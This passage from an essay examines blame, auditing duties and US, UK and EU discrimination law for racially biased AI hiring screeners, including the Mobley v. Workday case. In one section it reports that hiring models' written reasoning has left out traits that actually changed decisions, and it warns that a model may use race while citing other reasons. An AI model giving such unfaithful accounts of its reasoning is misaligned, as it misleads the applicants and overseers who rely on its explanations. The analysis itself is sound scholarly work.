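The first premise is about blame. Someone can owe compensation without being to blame, so even a developer with a good excuse may owe the applicants something.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give an example that supports the first two premises. A doctor gives a drug to a patient with a heart condition, sincerely believing it is safe, and the patient dies. The doctor had received literature warning of this danger but was too lazy to read it. They say we should judge the doctor by the probabilities he would have assigned if he had read the warnings.

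Their measure of blameworthiness also takes account of how much it would have cost to act differently. Let δ be the amount by which the action *a* made a bad outcome more likely than the alternative *a*′ would have. If *c* is the cost of an action to the person who takes it, the degree of blameworthiness relative to that alternative is

δ × [*N* − max(*c*(*a*′) − *c*(*a*), 0)] / *N*

*N* is a number larger than the cost of any available action, and a larger *N* gives cost less weight. Suppose a developer should have seen a 30% chance that a screener trained on past decisions would penalise Black applicants, and that checking and fixing it would have cut the chance to 5%. Then δ is 0.25. If *N* is 100 and the check costs 10 more than doing nothing, the developer's blameworthiness is 0.25 × (100 − 10)/100 = 0.225. If the check costs 80 more, it is 0.05.

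The formula shows how cost can reduce blame, but not what the developer should have known, which is the main point in dispute. The doctor also had to do less than the developer would, since he only had to read what someone else had discovered, while a developer who probes a network has to produce the evidence. In that respect the developer is more like a drug company, which we expect to test its products because it profits from them while patients bear the risk. *Operational Agency* (2026) makes the same comparison, arguing that a developer can't claim ignorance of a risk identified in its own system's logs, just as a drug company can't call a side effect unforeseeable when it was predictable from its clinical data.

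### Whether probing is a reasonable check

Some harms are easy to find without a probe. A developer can catch A by changing the names on a few hundred résumés, and one who didn't try that has a poor excuse, whatever the state of research on activations. Goyal and colleagues found that access to activations helped little in measuring the gap between two groups' average predictions, as we'd expect, because the gap depends on the outputs. Across 1,650 small classifiers, allowing an auditor more queries typically reduced the error in the estimated gap by 0.04 to 0.10, while access to the classifier's inner layers reduced it by 0.01 to 0.03.

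An internal check is more useful for C, because a name swap wouldn't change its score. C's developer could probe its layers to find the quantity that predicts race with 95% accuracy, then change that quantity to confirm that the score depends on it.

*Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* (2018) reports a suggestion that developers probably have a duty to provide checks for faulty inputs if the checks are inexpensive, harmless and simple. Probing a hiring model is now often inexpensive, but it isn't yet simple. Probes take little compute. The ones that Goyal and colleagues used to detect lies had at most 30,000 parameters, while the language models had between 24 and 72 billion. Obtaining the labels may be more expensive, since the developer needs to know the race of many applicants, some of whom would rather not give it. Interventions also take skill to carry out and interpret.

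False alarms are a bigger obstacle. A race probe would probably succeed on most models that read résumés, so a developer who had to rebuild every flagged model would have to rebuild nearly all of them, including ones like B that treat nobody worse because of race. A positive result can therefore create at most a duty to investigate further, by intervening on the trait and checking whether scores change. A negative result doesn't fully discharge that duty either.

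With these qualifications, the third premise seems right for a company that sells hiring software to many employers, has labelled data and employs people who can run the tests. It is much less convincing for a small firm that adapts someone else's model, or for traits such as disability that applicants often don't disclose. It isn't yet true of lie detection, where the available probes fail on lies that differ from those in their training data.

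### People who can't look and people who would rather not

An employer who rents a screening service usually sees only a score. It can't have a duty to examine activations it has no access to, but it can run its own name-swap tests and ask the developer for test results before signing a contract. If the developer refuses, the employer knows it is buying a service nobody will vouch for. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) discusses cases in which different companies supply the data, train the model, adapt it and deploy it. It suggests borrowing from the rules for cleaning up polluted sites, which hold each contributor liable for its share unless it proves otherwise. That would put the burden of proof on the companies that can look inside the model rather than on a rejected applicant.

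Outside auditors could help, but companies resist giving them access, citing trade secrets and privacy. Goyal and colleagues tested whether auditors could detect a dishonest developer who answers a query with the model's response to some other input. Auditors who saw only the model's yes-or-no predictions did no better than guessing. Their AUROC rose by 0.08 on average when they could also see the raw score, by 0.06 with the last hidden layer, and by another 0.05 with earlier layers, back to the one nearest the input. Access to activations may therefore matter more for checking a company's honesty about its model than for measuring the model's racial gap.

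A developer also has a reason not to check its model for a racial penalty. If it finds one, it has to fix the problem, perhaps lose accuracy, and keep a record that a court might later see. A rule that holds developers responsible only for what they discovered would make this worse, because the safest policy would be to discover nothing. Under the second premise, skipping a check is no excuse, which removes that advantage. This works only if people can agree on what counts as a reasonable check. If the standard depends on what companies normally do, they can keep it low by all declining to check. *Operational Agency* would go further and treat developers as knowing the risks reflected in their training data. For a language model trained on much of the internet, that would mean assuming its developer knew of almost every risk anyone had written about.

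### Dividing the duties for A and C

The developer of A should have swapped the names before selling it. When the score changed, the developer should have traced the change to *r*, removed the penalty and told existing customers, who had been rejecting people because of it. The employer should run the same test on its own vacancies, because a model's bias can depend on the prompt and the job. An employer that finds the penalty can't keep turning Black applicants away while it waits for a fix, and it has to stop using A if the developer won't provide one.

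The duties for C are harder to assign, because no single party has all the relevant knowledge. Only the developer can find the internal quantity, measure how closely it tracks race and report what goes into it. The employer knows more about the job, so it can say whether a particular college provides relevant training, though it would struggle to explain why club membership should matter. Most of the responsibility moves to the employer if the developer reports the 95% figure and the employer uses C anyway without asking whether its inputs are relevant to the job, but stays with the developer if the developer withholds the figure or avoids measuring it.

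Both of them can act without first settling whether the quantity really represents race. The figure is high enough to require a justification whatever the quantity is called, and if the employer can't give one, it should use a different screener.

### What a rejected applicant is owed

Herrmann and Levinstein imagine language models that interview job candidates, recommend whom to hire and justify their recommendations. They warn that an employer who can't check the model's internal reasons can't ensure that the justification matches them, and that the model might be using race or gender while citing something else. Experiments on hiring models have already found cases where the written reasoning left out traits that changed the decision.

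Suppose the applicant whom A scores at 4 is told in a letter only that her employment record is too short. She may spend a year lengthening her record to overcome a penalty for her name, and she won't know that she has grounds for complaint.

She is owed a new decision without the penalty. Her score would then be 6, above the threshold of 5, so she should get an interview if the job is still open. If it isn't, she is owed some other remedy for the lost chance. She is also owed the reason that made the difference. She could act on being told that the same application would have succeeded under another name, but not on a description of A's activations. The employer sent the letter, so the employer must correct it, and the developer must supply any information needed to do so.

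An employer that sends such letters in good faith is making a mistake, and may be careless if it has never tested whether the stated reasons are the ones that affect the decision. If it learns of the penalty and keeps sending the letters, it is deceiving applicants, and we can conclude this without knowing what the model believes.

An applicant whom C rejects might receive a letter that gives her "educational and social background" as the reason. The employer owes her a list of what lowered her score, including her postcode, college and clubs, and the fact that together these predict race for 95% of applicants, so that she can argue about the label herself. It can't be obliged to admit that the label means race, because it may sincerely dispute that.

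## What the law asks about a model's inner workings

The main federal statute on employment discrimination in the United States is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers to refuse to hire someone "because of" race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An applicant who sues over a screener can claim disparate treatment, disparate impact or both, and the two claims require very different evidence about how the screener works.

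### Disparate treatment

In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), a case about workers fired for being gay or transgender, the US Supreme Court read "because of" as a test of but-for causation. Under this test, a judge asks whether changing one fact would have changed the outcome. If a man who is attracted to men loses his job, and a woman who is attracted to men would have kept it, his sex is a cause of the firing, even if there are others.

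Changing *r* in screener A comes close to running this test. A fails it and B passes. For C, the result depends on whether changing an applicant's race also changes her postcode, college and clubs. In *Bostock*, the Court imagined a job application with a single box to tick for anyone who is Black or Catholic, and said that an employer who rejected everyone who ticked it would break the law even if it never learned any applicant's race. So C's employer can't defend itself just by saying it had no data on race. But the example only partly helps the applicant, because C's mixture, unlike the box, doesn't refer to race explicitly.

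A disparate treatment claim usually requires discriminatory intent as well as causation. *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979) concerned a law that gave veterans priority for state jobs when nearly all veterans were men. The Supreme Court upheld the law and said that a discriminatory purpose means choosing a policy at least partly "because of" its harm to a group, "not merely 'in spite of'" that harm. *Feeney* was a constitutional case, but courts also draw on it in employment cases. An employer who knows that C's quantity predicts race and keeps it for its accuracy is acting "in spite of" the effect. An employer who doesn't know about A's penalty doesn't intend it either, but if the employer received a report showing the penalty and kept using A for months, that would be evidence of intent.

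In *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination*, a 2026 essay in the *Stanford Law Review*, Swisher calls these intent tests "essentially useless" for algorithms because statistical optimisation has no intent. This is slightly overstated, since Swisher accepts that the people who build or use a system can have discriminatory intent, and the causal part of a discrimination claim is easier to test on a network than on a manager.

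In a July 2025 memo on organisations that receive federal funds, the US Attorney General called neutral criteria unlawful if "implemented with the intent to advantage or disadvantage individuals based on protected characteristics", according to the law firm Pillsbury. The memo's examples include recruiting from places or institutions chosen for their racial makeup. C uses similar information, but nobody selected it for that reason, so C would probably meet the memo's standard. The memo is non-binding, as Debevoise's *Key Takeaways* (2025) points out.

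### Disparate impact

An applicant who claims disparate impact doesn't have to prove intent. She must first show that a particular practice causes a racial disparity. Federal guidelines treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of such a disparity. Each of the three screeners selects Black applicants at 30/40, or 75%, of the White rate, so all three fall below that threshold by the same amount. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. Even if the employer succeeds, the applicant can win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt.

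Swisher objects that when a model combines a hundred features, there may be no single practice to blame. Title VII has partly dealt with this since 1991 by letting a plaintiff challenge a whole decision process as one practice if its parts can't be separated for analysis.

Evidence from inside a model could help at each stage. An expert could identify C's mixture as the source of the gap, then check whether the mixture predicts job performance among applicants of the same race. If an edited version of the model selected equally good workers with a smaller gap, it could serve as the less discriminatory alternative.

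### Direct discrimination in the UK and the EU

Claimants alleging direct discrimination in the UK and the EU don't generally have to prove intent. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council let people of state pension age swim free. That age was 60 for women and 65 for men. Mr James and his wife were both 61, so he had to pay and she did not. The House of Lords found this to be direct sex discrimination, although the council had only meant to help pensioners.

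The law set different pension ages for men and women, and British judges have since looked for a similarly exact correspondence before treating a neutral criterion as the protected attribute itself. Neither C's 95% correspondence nor the link between names and race in A is exact, so A's applicant would do better to argue that race was the reason for the penalty. It is unclear whether a court would look for that reason in A's calculation or in the minds of the managers whose decisions A learned from.

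The EU's Court of Justice took a broader approach in *CHEZ* (2015). A Bulgarian electricity company had put its meters about six metres up, out of customers' reach, in a mostly Roma district but not in other districts. The Court held that this was direct discrimination if ethnic origin was the reason for it, and left the Bulgarian court to decide whether it was. The woman who complained ran a shop in the district and wasn't Roma. By the same reasoning, a White applicant from a mostly Black postcode might have a claim against the employer using C if race explains why the postcode lowers her score.

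| Claim | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| US disparate treatment | Race affects the score, but someone must have intended it | Fails | Depends on what race consists of, and on intent |
| US disparate impact | Strong, as the penalty is very hard to justify | Depends on whether the job needs unbroken employment | Depends on whether the mixture predicts performance |
| UK direct discrimination | Likely to succeed if race was the reason for the penalty | Fails | Probably fails, as the match with race isn't exact |

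### A test based on information

Swisher thinks it is a mistake to ask whether a decision-maker "used" a protected attribute, and proposes using mutual information instead, the measure in Harding's first criterion. A model's classification would be presumptively discriminatory if it carried more than a set amount of information about race, such as 0.1 bits. In Swisher's example, a model recommends 400 of 500 White applicants and 100 of 500 Black applicants. Its recommendations carry 0.278 bits of information about race, which is above that threshold.

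The three screeners' decisions each carry about 0.008 bits of information about an applicant's race, so all three pass easily, even though they fall below the four-fifths benchmark. A screener could accept 65% of White applicants and 35% of Black applicants and still pass, at 0.066 bits. A legislature could choose a lower limit, but A, B and C would still get the same result because the test measures only their outputs.

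Applying the test to categories inside a model would give the wrong result. C's quantity carries at least 0.71 bits of information about race. If *r* again matches race for 90% of each group, it carries 0.53 bits in both A and B, and B would fail because of a number it doesn't use. The test would need a second condition, such as the influence requirement in Datta and colleagues' definition of proxy use.

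Swisher also proposes assessments before deployment. A company would have to state what categories its system creates, how they relate to protected groups and what consequences they are likely to have. If this requirement covered internal categories, C's developer would have to look for the mixture.

### Whether correcting for race is treatment because of race

Suppose A's developer removes the penalty by overwriting *r* with 0.5 for everyone. The network still infers each applicant's race before the correction discards the result. A White applicant with *e* = 5.5 and *r* = 0 used to score 5.5 and get an interview. His score is now 4.5, so he is rejected, and he could argue that the developer changed his score because of race.

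Some law would support him. Title VII forbids employers to adjust employment test scores by race, though a court would have to decide whether a résumé screener is such a test. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven threw out a promotion exam because too few Black firefighters did well enough on it. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, since the city had no strong basis for expecting to lose a disparate impact case. In *Students for Fair Admissions* (2023), the Court also ruled against race-conscious university admissions.

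The developer could apply *Bostock*'s test to the corrected model and reply that race no longer makes a difference to the decision, because swapping the name no longer changes anyone's score. Swisher similarly defends limits on a model's link to race, arguing that they govern a system's design and don't give anyone a benefit or burden because of race, but concedes that an "antagonistic court" might disagree.

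For A, the developer has the better argument, because the correction removes a racial penalty and puts nothing in its place. Setting *r* to 0 for everyone would be safer, since it wouldn't lower any applicant's score. Other corrections, such as full linear erasure of race, are harder to defend. Erasure made B add 1.10 points for a name more common among Black Americans, so a White applicant could make the same complaint about B that a Black applicant makes about A. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court confirmed that members of majority groups don't face a higher standard of proof. The ruling also matters for the many current language models that favour Black names.

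Another proposal is to use race labels in training and withhold them from the deployed model. *Ricci* offers some support, because the Court said that before giving a test, employers may consider how to design it to be fair to everyone. Swisher also cites the legal scholar Jason Bent's argument that some race-aware constraints of this kind should survive legal challenge.

But a model can bring race back in through other data. Suppose a developer retrains B until Black and White applicants have the same average score. If *e* averages 5 for Black applicants and 6 for White ones, training could arrive at

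score = *e* + 1.25*r*

Both groups then average 6.125. The deployed model isn't given an applicant's race, but it adds 1.25 points for a Black-sounding name. Deleting names would prevent this, but the model might learn to use colleges or clubs instead. Withholding race from the deployed model is therefore a weak safeguard if the developer trained it to close the gap. The safeguard is better if the developer trained the model to ignore names, and a name-swap test can check whether that training worked.

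### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in 2023 after employers using its software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. His résumé lists Morehouse, a historically Black college, which the plaintiffs say could have signalled his race (Columbus' BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). Language models in Karvonen and Marks's study favoured applicants with a Morehouse connection, so the effect of listing the college would need to be tested on Workday's own tools.

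Labor and Employment Law Insights (2025) reports that in July 2024 the court dismissed the intentional discrimination claims but allowed the disparate impact claims, on the theory that Workday acts as an agent of employers. Swisher says the intentional discrimination claims were dismissed because an algorithm has no intent. Columbus' BIN 1230 describes a narrower ruling, in which the judge rejected claims that *Workday* intended its tools to discriminate. That ruling would not settle what happens if a company knew of a penalty like A's.

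In May 2025, the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* allowed other applicants to join the age discrimination claim against Workday, and more than 15,000 have. In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked to bring class claims as well. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked the judge to break up the group bringing the age claim. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's arguments. The company says there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the people who joined, and that the plaintiffs' expert declined to give an opinion on causation. It also says plaintiffs report the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that hadn't. That comparison is weaker than it sounds, because people who join a lawsuit over rejections will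 mostly have rejections to report. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

The plaintiffs have also tried to get Workday's own tests for bias. In May 2026 a magistrate judge refused, because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the tests to give legal advice. Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed* explains that attorney-client privilege also covered the testing code and results, and that the district judge, Rita Lin, let the decision stand in June. The protection covers the lawyers' choices about what to test but not raw applicant data, and Workday could lose it by citing the results in court as proof that its tools are fair.

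In *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, the lawyers Maatman, Brown and Underwood advise companies to run bias tests under the direction of counsel. A developer that follows this advice can examine its model's inner workings, as it arguably has a moral duty to do, and keep the findings from the people they concern.

The magistrate judge also found that Workday doesn't control its customers' applicant data, though she ordered it to produce its federal filings about its own workforce. In an earlier discovery order in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (Northern District of California, 2025), she accepted Workday's statement that no data exists on the group membership of the people in its bias evaluation data. Swisher says companies can ordinarily calculate mutual information without collecting anything new, but they can't do so without knowing applicants' race. An expert would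 need the same information to train a probe.

### Federal, state and city rules

In April 2025 President Trump ordered the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports. The order can't repeal Title VII, so private plaintiffs such as Mobley can still sue, but they have lost the potential support of the EEOC, which has the power to investigate. The EEOC was perhaps not very active in this area, since it had never brought its own case over an employer's use of AI, even before the order, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026).

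States have moved the other way. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers that use AI in hiring from using zip codes as a proxy for protected groups, a ban that could cover part of C's mixture. Connecticut's SB 5, in force since October 2026, stops employers from citing their use of AI as a defence to a discrimination claim, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

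California's rules on automated hiring, in force since October 2025, define a proxy as a characteristic "closely correlated" with a protected one. C's quantity fits that definition well. The rules also make the quality and results of a company's anti-bias testing relevant to a claim or defence. A developer could offer interventions on activations as such evidence, but would have to disclose them.

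New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools, with fines of up to $1,500 per violation. The audit compares selection rates or scores between groups. Auditors would report the same ratio, 0.75, for A, B and C.

### Who could obtain evidence from inside a model

None of these rules requires anyone to examine a model's activations, and the *Mobley* rulings described here didn't weigh such evidence. A US plaintiff could ask the court to let her expert run new tests on the model. The privilege ruling wouldn't obviously prevent this, since lawyers didn't create the model's weights to give legal advice, but the company would probably object that the weights are trade secrets. CPA Practice Advisor's *AI Weeds Out Older and Minority Job Applicants, Lawsuit Against Workday Claims* also describes a January 2026 suit in which job applicants argue that the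 hiring platform Eightfold AI compiles credit reports on them. If it does, federal law would entitle them to see their files and dispute errors, though a file would contain data and perhaps a score, not activations.

Regulators in the EU will have stronger powers. The EU AI Act classes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk, so its providers must examine their data for bias, document the system and design it for human oversight. The Act set these duties to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. The Act gives market regulators access to a high-risk system's documentation and training data. If the documents aren't enough to establish whether someone has broken equality law, the bodies that enforce it can request technical tests. Providers may process data on race to detect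 and correct bias, under strict conditions and only until they have corrected it. This would help with the shortage of labels.

An EU applicant can also ask for an explanation under data protection law. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about an automated credit check, the Court of Justice held that a company must explain clearly how it used someone's data to reach the result, and that a complex formula isn't enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must submit the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see.

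Employers in the EU may sometimes want internal evidence themselves. In *Danfoss* (1989), women at a Danish company earned less on average than men under a pay system that nobody outside management could understand. The Court of Justice held that the employer then had to prove that the system didn't discriminate. An employer in that position that used screener B would want to prove that *r* has no effect on the score, and would need the developer's help.
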